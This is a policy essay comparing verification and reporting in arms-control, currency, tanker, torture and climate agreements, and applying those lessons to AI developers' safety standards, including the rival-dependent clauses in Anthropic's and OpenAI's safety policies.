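A country that breaks an arms treaty threatens the other parties directly, and they can respond by rearming. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists and watched the destruction, and for 13 years they could visit listed sites at short notice. Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

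The INF Treaty was a deep commitment with unusually intrusive checks, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. It remained in force after inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it had detected through its own intelligence. Russia denied this. The United States kept to the treaty for more than four years after that, then suspended it in February 2019 and left in August. Later that month it tested a ground-launched missile that flew farther than the treaty had allowed. Russia's conduct explains only part of the decision to leave, because American officials also wanted to match China, which had many such missiles and had never been a party.

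New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when they moved or converted weapons, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, so a country that made a false declaration risked being caught.

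The limit seems to have had some effect on Russia, though the commitment looked shallow at first. Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads in the first exchange, which was already under the limit, so it could have complied without removing any. Its count rose to 1,796 in 2016, then fell to 1,444 by the February 2018 deadline.

The United States and Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons. The United States then withheld its own twice-yearly data, and in June it stopped sending most notifications.

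Each country matched the other's secrecy while saying that it would keep to the limits, so the reciprocity was in reporting rather than in weapons. With less information, the State Department could not confirm in its report on 2024 that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the year, and thought it might have gone slightly over at times. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep observing them. Putin's offer was a conditional promise much like the ones at Davos, except that the two countries had once had a way to check such a promise and had given it up over an unrelated dispute.

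The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has never had inspections. Since 1987 its parties have made yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, research on defence against biological weapons, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. A small UN office collects and circulates the declarations, but nobody checks whether they are true. Around 70 parties submitted one each year in the early 2010s, rising to a little over 100 of the nearly 190 parties in the mid-2020s. Many governments let only the other parties read theirs.

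The Soviet Union took part in the early declarations while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, later wrote that he had believed the United States was hiding a similar one until he visited American sites in December 1991. If his memoir is right, the visit reassured him after American declarations had failed to. But he was only one official, and the programme had many other supporters.

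Unchecked declarations also make it hard for an innocent country to clear its name. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. UN officials said they knew of no such programme, and the Security Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation, but neither side could point to earlier inspection records.

Checking alone may not explain why the missile treaties succeeded and the biological one failed, because the weapons also differed in how easily they could be checked. Governments could check missiles partly because missiles are large and easy to count, whereas a laboratory that makes vaccines can look a lot like one that makes weapons. AI development is more like the laboratory, since a company can use the same computers and staff for a permitted training run and a forbidden one.

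### Currency rules and neighbouring countries

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) provides a better test of whether countries follow one another, because it involves many more countries. A member that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports and interest on loans. For example, an importer who owes money abroad must be able to get the foreign currency to pay. Members can delay acceptance indefinitely, but they cannot withdraw it.

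The IMF consults governments and publishes data showing whether a country restricts payments. It can declare a violator ineligible for loans but has rarely used its formal penalties. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly records from 1982 to 1995 to examine which of the countries that had accepted Article VIII nevertheless kept their promise not to restrict payments.

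A country was much more likely to break its promise if others in its region were breaking theirs. When regional violations rose from one standard deviation below the average to one above, the estimated chance that a country would impose restrictions rose by 62 percentage points, the largest effect in the model. A similar rise in respect for the rule of law at home lowered the chance by 45 points. Countries were also more likely to accept Article VIII when their neighbours had.

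Simmons attributes this mainly to investors, although it looks like conditional cooperation. If one country restricts payments while its neighbours don't, investors may conclude that it is unreliable and take their business next door. If the whole region restricts payments, they may blame a crisis, and punishing every country would cost them too much. A government therefore has less to lose from breaking the rule when its neighbours also break it, whether or not it feels cheated by them or wants to retaliate.

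Neighbouring countries might also behave alike because they suffer the same economic shocks. Simmons controls for trade, growth, reserves and interest rates, and the pattern remains, but she concedes that shared pressures could still explain some of it. In describing the regional measure, she also doesn't say whether it excludes the country's own record. If it includes that record, a country that imposed restrictions would raise its own region's figure, and some of the correlation would be automatic.

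The same reservations would apply to AI companies. If three developers shortened their testing in the same quarter, they might be copying one another, or their investors might all have become impatient. Investors might also forgive a company for violating the standard when its rivals do. The company's compliance would then depend on its rivals' compliance, even if its chief executive didn't care what they did.

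### Did signing make a difference?

Simmons also compared members that had accepted Article VIII with those that had not. In similar economic conditions, acceptance lowered the estimated chance of restrictions from 87 to 69 per cent. The effect was largest, at 27 percentage points, about two years after a country had last restricted payments, and had almost disappeared after six years.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the countries that signed were different from the start. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug, so that nobody can tell the effect of the drug from the effect of whatever made them choose it. In her data, covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of their yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But the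 IMF generally urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent around four years before they did so.

Some of the reasons governments sign, such as a sincere belief in open markets, do not appear in any data. Von Stein therefore built a statistical model with one equation for whether a country signs and separate equations for whether signatories and non-signatories restrict payments. The model attributes any correlation between the unexplained parts of signing and later behaviour to selection. She found a strong correlation among signatories. After she adjusted for it, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

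Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select governments and constrain them. Promises that are damaging to break will attract governments that expect to keep them, and may still bind those governments when compliance becomes inconvenient. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that countries may have lifted their restrictions in preparation for signing. If so, some of the improvement that von Stein attributes to selection is an effect of the treaty.

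They also found technical problems in her model. When they switched off just its correction for selection, the estimated first-year effect rose only from 10 to 14 points. Most of the gap between her results and the original ones therefore came from other choices, such as how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins then matched signatories with non-signatories that had a similar history of restrictions and estimated chance of signing. They also compared the two groups on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points, so the true figure could be close to von Stein's 13 or to the original 27. Simmons and Hopkins found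 suitable matches for at most 47 of 66 signatories, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between the groups.

Article VIII probably had some effect, at least in the first year or two, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. The dispute matters a great deal for judging whether an AI safety standard has made anyone safer. It matters less to developer A when deciding whether to comply, because A only needs to know that its rival B will probably comply, and A may be able to infer that from B's signature even if signing didn't change B's behavior. Von Stein thinks Article VIII worked mainly in this way, by screening out countries that were unlikely to comply.

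However, screening has two weaknesses as a source of reassurance. First, if B complies only because compliance suits it, B may stop when its circumstances change, so A would have to watch B's finances and market position as well as its compliance reports. Second, a standard screens companies only if joining is harder for those that won't comply. Responsible Care, which attracted the dirtier chemical companies, did not do this.

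### Oil tankers

The rules on oil tankers allow a comparison whose result selection cannot easily explain. After delivering a cargo, tankers used to fill some of their empty tanks with seawater for stability, wash out the rest, and pump the oily water into the sea. According to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995), about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, stayed behind in the tanks. Tankers were discharging a million tons or more of oil a year this way, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents.

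The international convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, addressed the problem with two kinds of rule. The first limited discharges to clean water within 50 miles of the coast, 60 litres of oil per mile elsewhere, and a total of 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity over the whole voyage. For the average tanker, that total is less than 7 of the 400 tons. The second required equipment. Depending on its age, a tanker needed separate tanks for seawater, a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water, or both.

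Tankers would have caused almost no discharge pollution if they had obeyed the limits. But a captain could break them at night in mid-ocean, and the main record of what he had released was his own crew's log. Aircraft could find an oil slick without finding the ship responsible. When they did find a ship that had released more than 60 litres of oil per mile, only the country where it was registered could prosecute. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could have caught ships that arrived with suspiciously clean tanks, but exporting countries had little reason to look. Many governments also did not submit the reports they were supposed to make on their enforcement.

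Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance with rules on tanker equipment than with limits on oil discharges at sea. Owners had strong economic reasons to violate both kinds of rule. Both applied to the same countries in the same years, so the difference can't be due to which countries had joined. Mitchell attributes it to the design of the rules. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had the right tanks, and could detain it if it did not.

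The result also goes against the idea that parties comply only when compliance is easy, because the more expensive rule had the better compliance record. Separate tanks cost up to $5 million a ship and another $1,500 a voyage, while the discharge limits could save about $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. The shipping industry preferred the limits, and most shipping countries had opposed the tanks. They agreed to them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

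Fear of punishment was only part of the reason. In a companion article from the same year, Mitchell writes that the rules succeeded by preventing most violations. An owner who wanted a tanker without separate tanks needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, and none of them had much reason to help. The equipment rule may also have reassured law-abiding owners that competitors could not undercut them by leaving the tanks out. But the rule did not depend on that reassurance, because an owner who expected every rival to cheat would still have found it hard to use a non-compliant ship.

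A safety standard for AI could similarly concentrate on what an inspector can see before a model goes into use, such as who has access to its weights or whether the company keeps tamper-resistant records of its training runs. A limit on what staff do with an internal model is more like a limit on discharges, because the company would write the only record. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company can reconfigure software the day after an inspection far more easily than a shipowner can rebuild a ship.

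### Torture

Creamer and Simmons (2019) argue in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* that reports under the UN Convention Against Torture work through domestic pressure. If the reports do improve compliance, fear of being exploited by other parties is unlikely to be the reason, because a government that tortures its own citizens usually does no direct harm to the treaty's other parties.

Each government must report within a year of joining and at least every four years after that. A committee of independent experts reads the report, compares it with what human rights groups and UN investigators have found, and questions the government's representatives. It then publishes recommendations. The committee cannot make a government follow them or even submit a report. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties had never submitted a first report, and another 37 had a later report overdue.

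Many of the reports are also evasive. According to Creamer and Simmons, authoritarian governments tend to hide their failings, while democracies generally admit more. New democracies are less likely to report, but those that do tend to be candid. Creamer and Simmons argue that even a misleading report can be useful, because publishing it gives campaigners an occasion to submit their own account, journalists a reason to write about the subject and legislators a list of recommendations to debate. They found evidence of all three in a sample of Latin American countries.

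The committee also helps settle what the rules mean. In 2006 it rejected the American government's position that torture was limited to acts that cause "prolonged mental harm". A body that reviewed AI companies' reports could similarly clarify a vague duty such as "appropriate" testing, which would make later reports easier to compare.

Creamer and Simmons find that, across countries, repeated participation in this process was followed by modest reductions in torture. Selection may again explain this, since a government that has decided to reform its police may also be more willing to face the committee. Governments with better records were not more likely to report, which is evidence against selection, but past records might not reflect a recent decision to reform.

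Joining the convention is a poor guide to whether a government intends to comply. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, suggest that some authoritarian governments sign it and then openly violate it to show their opponents at home how far they will go to stay in power. This is the reverse of the screening that von Stein found in the currency case. The reviews may still do some good in such countries.

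Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting and Rights*, found that whether a country submitted its reports depended heavily on whether neighbouring countries submitted theirs. Reporting can therefore depend on what others do even when the conduct being reported does not. If most AI developers began to publish compliance reports, the others might follow to avoid standing out, but this would not show that any developer's safety measures depended on those of its rivals.

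### Where reciprocity was possible

A report can support conditional cooperation only if the other parties can believe it, care whether it is true, and can respond to a violation in kind. The cases differ on all three.

| Treaty | Who checked the reports | Whether a violation harmed other parties | Whether they could respond in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **INF and New START** | The other party, until inspections ended | Yes, it threatened their security | Yes, by rearming or withholding data |
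| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Nobody | Potentially very much | Only with weapons they had also renounced |
| **IMF Article VIII** | IMF staff, through regular consultations | Somewhat, through unpaid exporters and lenders | Yes, but investors were the likelier enforcers |
| **MARPOL discharge limits** | Mostly nobody at sea | Somewhat, through polluted coasts | Yes, but only by polluting more |
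| **MARPOL equipment rules** | Inspectors in any port | Somewhat, through pollution and unfair competition | Yes, but detaining the ship worked better |
| **Convention Against Torture** | A committee of experts, with help from campaigners | Rarely | Not in any useful way |

Only the missile treaties met all three conditions, and they provide the clearest examples of reciprocity. They are also the weakest statistical evidence, because each had two main parties and ended amid wider disputes. The larger studies, on currency, tankers and torture, mostly show something other than reciprocity. Tanker owners complied because they had little choice, and governments that reduced torture were probably responding to their own citizens. An AI company whose conduct improved after it began to report might have changed for either reason.

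AI developers resemble the missile powers because one developer's violation can take customers from a rival and may expose it to a shared disaster, and the rival can easily respond by cutting its own safety measures. But their reports are more like the declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which competitors can read but cannot check. According to the theory, developers who cannot check each other's reports have little reason to rely on one another. An outside inspector could check the reports, but the tanker rules suggest that if the inspector could also keep non-compliant models out of use, compliance might not depend on developers trusting one another at all.

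## Pledges and reviews in climate agreements

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, experts check governments' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions, but they have no power comparable to a port inspector's power to detain a tanker. Each government chooses its own target, and most of the pressure to meet it comes from publicity. The reports are meant to build "mutual trust and confidence" (Article 13), which Chayes and Chayes would have called reassurance.

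### The Paris cycle and its record

Every five years, each party to the Paris Agreement must submit a pledge, officially a nationally determined contribution, that should go further than its last one. The party must pursue policies aimed at meeting the pledge, but it is not required to meet it. Every two years, it submits a transparency report with an inventory of its emissions and an account of its progress. Technical experts review the report and list areas for improvement, and other governments can then question the party about it.

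A global stocktake, also held every five years, compares the parties' combined efforts with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. It does not judge individual countries. According to UA.News' *Türkiye launches review of global climate pledges*, governments launched the second stocktake in November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, and it will end in 2028.

Few parties met the latest deadline for pledges, 10 February 2025. IIED's *Only 13 countries submitted 2035 climate targets on time* (2025) counts 13, and IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* counts 15. Figures in UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) imply 18. Most of the others submitted late. The total reached 65 in October 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2025), and 167 by 18 November 2026, out of 194 parties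 now that the United States has left. The figure of 167 comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that the Antalya conference failed to adopt.

Governments were more punctual with their first transparency reports, due on 31 December 2024. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. Based on UNFCCC figures, about 72 of the roughly 120 other parties appear to have submitted everything on time. By July 2026, 105 of 119 had submitted everything, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). Including voluntary reports, the total was 140 in mid-November. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

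Checking takes much longer than reporting. The first reports cover progress from 2020 to 2022, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). By November 2026, experts had finished 112 reviews, but only 80 parties had taken part in the questioning by other governments. Some governments will therefore answer questions in 2027 about what they did in 2022.

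### What happens to a party that does not report

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee opened 208 cases in 2025, 171 over missing pledges and 37 over missing or incomplete reports. It writes to each government to ask for an explanation and offer help, and it can recommend a plan of action or formally find that the party has not submitted a required pledge or report. It cannot impose a penalty, and UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes its role as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Governments that replied in 2025 mentioned shortages of staff, money and data, and in some cases armed conflict. If these explanations are honest, they support Chayes and Chayes' view that most failures to comply are not deliberate.

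In July 2026, twelve parties had still not answered any of the committee's messages, and its members disagreed about whether to name them. In September they decided to do so. When the annual report came out, only the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea remained on the list, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*. The prospect of being named may have prompted some of the others to reply, but the committee had also sent reminders and invited all twelve to a consultation. Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina had no new pledge either, but the committee did not name them, apparently because they had answered its messages.

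The committee mostly checks whether governments have submitted their documents. It can take up serious and persistent faults in a report only if the government concerned agrees, and in July 2026 its members were still working out which faults would count as serious and persistent.

Nearly all parties have made pledges, but the pledges are not deep. The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* reports that the pledges of 154 parties would together cut global emissions by 6 per cent from 2019 levels by 2035, compared with the 60 per cent needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that the new targets did not meaningfully improve the outlook for 2100. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have expected this result from an agreement that lets each party set its own target and has no penalty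 for missing it.

### An experiment with pledges and grades

Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) therefore built a laboratory version of its pledge-and-review process with 195 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of five.

Each student received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip that a student contributed, of either colour, paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Since a group had only 25 black chips, it had to contribute some of the more valuable red chips to reduce the chance of loss.

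Above the threshold, each extra chip lowered the chance of the loss by 2 percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each member. Including the direct return, contributing a red chip brought the contributor €0.45 and the whole group €2.25. A student who cared only about money would have kept it. Each student would have ended up with €14.50, including a starting fund, if everyone kept everything, and with €24 if everyone cooperated fully.

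Each student first proposed a target for the group, and the middle proposal became the target. The students then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone saw all the figures after each stage. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), after the pledges, between the two contributions or at the end. The grades had no effect on anyone's earnings, so in theory they were cheap talk, as Barrett (2015) pointed out.

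Grading raised average pledges in all three versions that used it, although some of the differences from the version without grades were only weakly significant. It seems to have done so by first raising the targets. Students who knew that a review would follow the pledges or the final contributions proposed group targets about 13 chips higher, and groups with higher targets pledged more.

The evidence that grading raised contributions is much weaker. When students graded one another after the pledges or between the two stages, contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ungraded version. When they graded at the end, contributions were 19 per cent higher on average, which would have cut the chance of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent. With only ten groups in each of those versions, that difference fell just short of statistical significance at the 10 per cent level (p =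 0.112).

People received the grades after their last decision, so the grades could affect conduct only if people anticipated them, and any effect probably came from pride or shame. The ungraded groups saw the same pledges and contributions, so the effect did not come from better information about the others. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding grades to transparency, but not the effect of transparency itself.

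Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment provides evidence that the students cooperated conditionally. Students contributed about 0.77 more chips for each extra chip they expected the others to contribute on average, after controlling for pledges and targets. Eleven groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of these included anyone who had given five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.66 such free riders. Barrett and Dannenberg report that conditional cooperators responded to free riders by giving less in the second stage, so accurate information about contributions helped some groups and hurt others.

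The timing of the review also affected what students rewarded. When they had seen only pledges, they gave better grades to those who promised more. When they graded each other between the two contributions, their grades depended on what the others had given so far, and pledges made no clear difference. At the end, a high pledge made a student's grade worse, because people who had promised a lot often didn't keep their promises. A body that reviews AI companies' safety frameworks before seeing how the companies apply them could likewise reward ambitious promises.

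### Where experts expect shame to work

Real governments answer to voters, journalists and opposition parties, which had no counterparts in Magdeburg. In 2023 Astrid Dannenberg, Marcel Lumkowsky, Emily Carlton and David Victor published a survey of several hundred experts in climate diplomacy and science about naming and shaming under the Paris Agreement. The experts expected it to work best in countries with good political institutions, strong public concern about climate change, and ambitious and credible pledges. They therefore expected it to do most for countries that were already fairly willing to act. North Korea, one of the three countries that the committee named, is very far from that description.

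The survey records what experts expected, which may prove wrong. Still, it suggests that a bad report affects a country only if people there care about it. For an AI company, the equivalent might be staff who would resign or customers who would leave. A company without either would lose little from a bad report unless its rivals or a regulator responded.

### Do countries wait for one another?

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little public support for restraining fossil fuel use if and only if other countries did the same, although diplomats often talk as though countries will cut emissions only on that condition. Their surveys covered the United States and 25 other countries. Respondents were more willing to reciprocate by imposing economic sanctions on polluting countries or shaming them publicly, especially if those countries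 had broken a treaty.

Other surveys complicate this only slightly. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve reported in 2013 that people in four rich countries preferred climate agreements with more participants. But in a 2019 study, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer told people in the United States and China that other countries might miss their targets, and support for the Paris Agreement hardly fell. Voters seem to prefer that other countries cooperate, without making it a condition of their support.

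Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger made a similar argument about governments in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). Their review found only weak evidence that fear of free riding holds back climate policy. They argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and that the main conflict is domestic, between those who would gain from the policies and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

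Countries have sometimes continued to cooperate on climate when others did not. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union and Japan ratified it in 2002. The EU later promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, or by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never declared that condition met, yet its emissions in 2020 were about 30 per cent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. About 150 parties submitted their latest Paris pledges after President Trump had ordered the United States to leave the agreement in January 2025, although they may have pledged less than they otherwise would have.

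Some events fit either explanation. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that required new cuts from rich countries but not from developing ones. Senators may have sincerely feared free riding. Those from coal states may also have found in it a respectable reason to oppose a treaty they would have disliked anyway, and the same resolution rejected any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. Aklin and Mildenberger accept that the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

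In a 2023 reply, Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg objected that unconditional behaviour is not evidence against free riding. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, developer A violates the standard whatever B does. Free riding fully explains this, but an observer who saw that A never reacted to B might wrongly rule it out. A free-riding country may also adopt some climate policies, because cleaner air and cheaper solar power benefit it directly, but it will do less than countries would choose if they decided together.

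Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, and their reply means that the evidence cannot settle why governments do so little. But the two explanations have much the same implication for reporting. If a government's policy depends on a fight between domestic interests, learning that other countries have kept their pledges will seldom change it. If the government is free riding in a prisoner's dilemma, learning that others have complied will not change its policy either. Reassurance has a large effect only on governments that are holding back because they doubt that others will do their part, and neither explanation says that most governments are in that position.

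The two explanations call for different remedies. If domestic conflict is the obstacle, reports are most useful to the groups that want stronger policies, much as reviews under the torture convention gave campaigners something to cite. If free riding is the obstacle, governments need penalties, or an agreement that obliges each of them to do more when others show restraint.

### "I will if you will"

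David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed a conditional climate agreement in *Price carbon — I will if you will*, published in Nature in October 2015, shortly before the Paris conference. Countries would negotiate one minimum price on carbon emissions instead of choosing separate targets, and each would charge at least that price if the others did too.

The earlier public goods game with four people shows why this might work better than individual pledges. When they choose their contributions separately, each person loses 0.6 tokens for every token they give. If instead each person proposes a contribution and all four must give the lowest amount proposed, raising that amount by one token means that each person gives one more token and gets back 1.6, because the other three also give one more. Proposing all 20 tokens is then everyone's best choice, and it carries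 no risk because nobody has to give more than the lowest proposal.

A minimum-participation clause also protects parties from acting alone, but it only sets who must join before the duties begin. A common commitment also sets how much every party must do, and it gives even selfish parties a reason to propose more. Laboratory games have also raised contributions by having individual pledges take effect only if everyone accepts the whole set, perhaps because participants can test one another's willingness without risk.

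Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels tested common commitments in an experiment published in 2021, with participants who differed in how much they gained from cooperation and how much it cost them. Negotiating a single uniform commitment led to more cooperation than negotiating individual commitments, as countries do under the Paris Agreement, or a common agreement with terms tailored to each participant, which resembled the Kyoto Protocol. This was true with or without enforcement, but enforcement helped uniform commitments most.

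A common commitment removes the temptation to propose little, but it still needs enforcement because each party can gain by cheating. Once the four people have agreed to give 20 tokens, each would still gain 0.6 for every token they secretly kept. The parties would therefore no longer need reports to decide how much to promise, but they would still need them to check that the others were keeping the agreement.

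The lowest-proposal rule also lets one reluctant party hold back everyone else. Suppose the fourth person gets only 0.2 from each token. If all four contribute a token, that person gets back only 0.8, so they will propose zero and reduce everyone's contribution to zero. The other three would do better to proceed alone, since each would get back 1.2 for every token they contributed, although the fourth would then benefit without contributing. MacKay and his colleagues suggested that rich countries could use transfers to persuade poorer ones to accept a higher price. Such transfers seem unlikely between AI developers, for example Anthropic paying Meta to test Meta's models.

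AI developers could still agree on something similar, such as the number of days that outside evaluators get to examine each model before anyone uses it. If each developer proposed a number and the lowest applied to all, none would risk being held to more than its rivals. However, days of access measure safety much less directly than a carbon price measures the cost of polluting, because a developer could grant the full period and still make the evaluators' work difficult. A court would also be more likely to see an agreement between competitors in a common commitment than in separate pledges.

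### How far the climate comparison goes

Cooperation looks easier for AI developers than for countries in a climate agreement because there are fewer developers. The Paris Agreement has 194 parties, and Barrett and Dannenberg note that the incentive to free ride generally grows with the size of the group. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and each can follow what the others do far more closely than countries can follow one another.

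Slow reviews do less harm in climate agreements than they would under a safety standard for AI developers. Warming depends on emissions accumulated over many decades, so a country that misses its target for two years adds very little to the total, and it matters little if the others find out late. In the worked example of developers that pace their progress, the longest tolerable lag ranged from under a year to several years at moderate levels of danger. A review as slow as the first Paris cycle would have come too late in most of those cases.

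An AI developer gains more by violating a shared safety standard than a country does by missing its climate target. A country that keeps burning coal may save money and attract some factories from stricter countries, but it does not take over their economies. A developer that skips a month of testing could win its rivals' customers, and its lead could grow if the model helps with AI research. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to care whether it complied, while most governments lose little when another country misses its target.

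Governments' apparent indifference to one another's climate policies is therefore weak evidence that AI developers will be indifferent too. The effect of review on promises seems more likely to carry over, since a safety framework, like a climate pledge, is much easier to improve than the conduct it describes. Domestic conflict also has a counterpart within AI companies, where safety researchers and sales teams may want different things. A report that a rival has finished its testing could help the researchers win an argument they had been losing.

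## What AI developers have reported and how rivals responded

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish safety policies that describe how they may respond to careful or careless rivals. These written conditions are more definite than anything their executives said at Davos. The policies also have a record of several years, including outside grades, disclosed failures and one company's promise to match the other.

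### Conditions written into company policies

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Under an exception in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 made the most demanding measures generally depend on what rivals do. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates measures the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' progress or conduct changes what Anthropic must do.

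| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is ahead** | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| **Competitors are careful** | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
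| **One competitor has a better safeguard** | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress.

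Anthropic's promise to delay if it is ahead depends on rivals' capabilities, not their safety practices. If a rival credibly announces that it will soon finish a comparable model, Anthropic no longer has to delay on that ground. A capability report can therefore release a developer from a safety duty even if nobody has violated anything.

The promise about careful competitors has the highest possible compliance threshold, since one careless company with a highly capable model is enough to suspend it. If there are four competitors, all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 90 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it will have strong evidence about all four only 66 per cent of the time. Anthropic has neither duty to delay if a rival is both close behind and careless. The policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but does not promise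 to.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer builds or releases a model with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are more protective.

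Without evidence about rivals' safeguards, Anthropic keeps to its basic plan and OpenAI keeps its full requirements. Favourable compliance reports could raise Anthropic's obligations by showing that its rivals are careful, while unfavourable ones could lower OpenAI's by showing that a rival is careless.

OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, which limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. Two developers with this clause score 8 and 6, and a third without it scores 3. Neither of the first two may use the clause to drop below the other, but both could follow the third down to just above 3 if they judged that this would hardly add to the danger.

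Under the framework, rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own staff, decides whether the safeguards for a planned release are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The passage on that decision does not require rigorous confirmation or a public announcement. A competitor watching for OpenAI to invoke the formal clause could therefore miss a smaller adjustment made this way.

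In both companies, insiders judge whether the conditions hold. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the risk assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public purpose, must also approve it if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

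It is also doubtful whether a regulator could enforce these clauses. Anthropic says it addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California's law and the EU code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. If a conditional promise appears only in the voluntary document, breaking it may not violate the law.

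OpenAI's clause may change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

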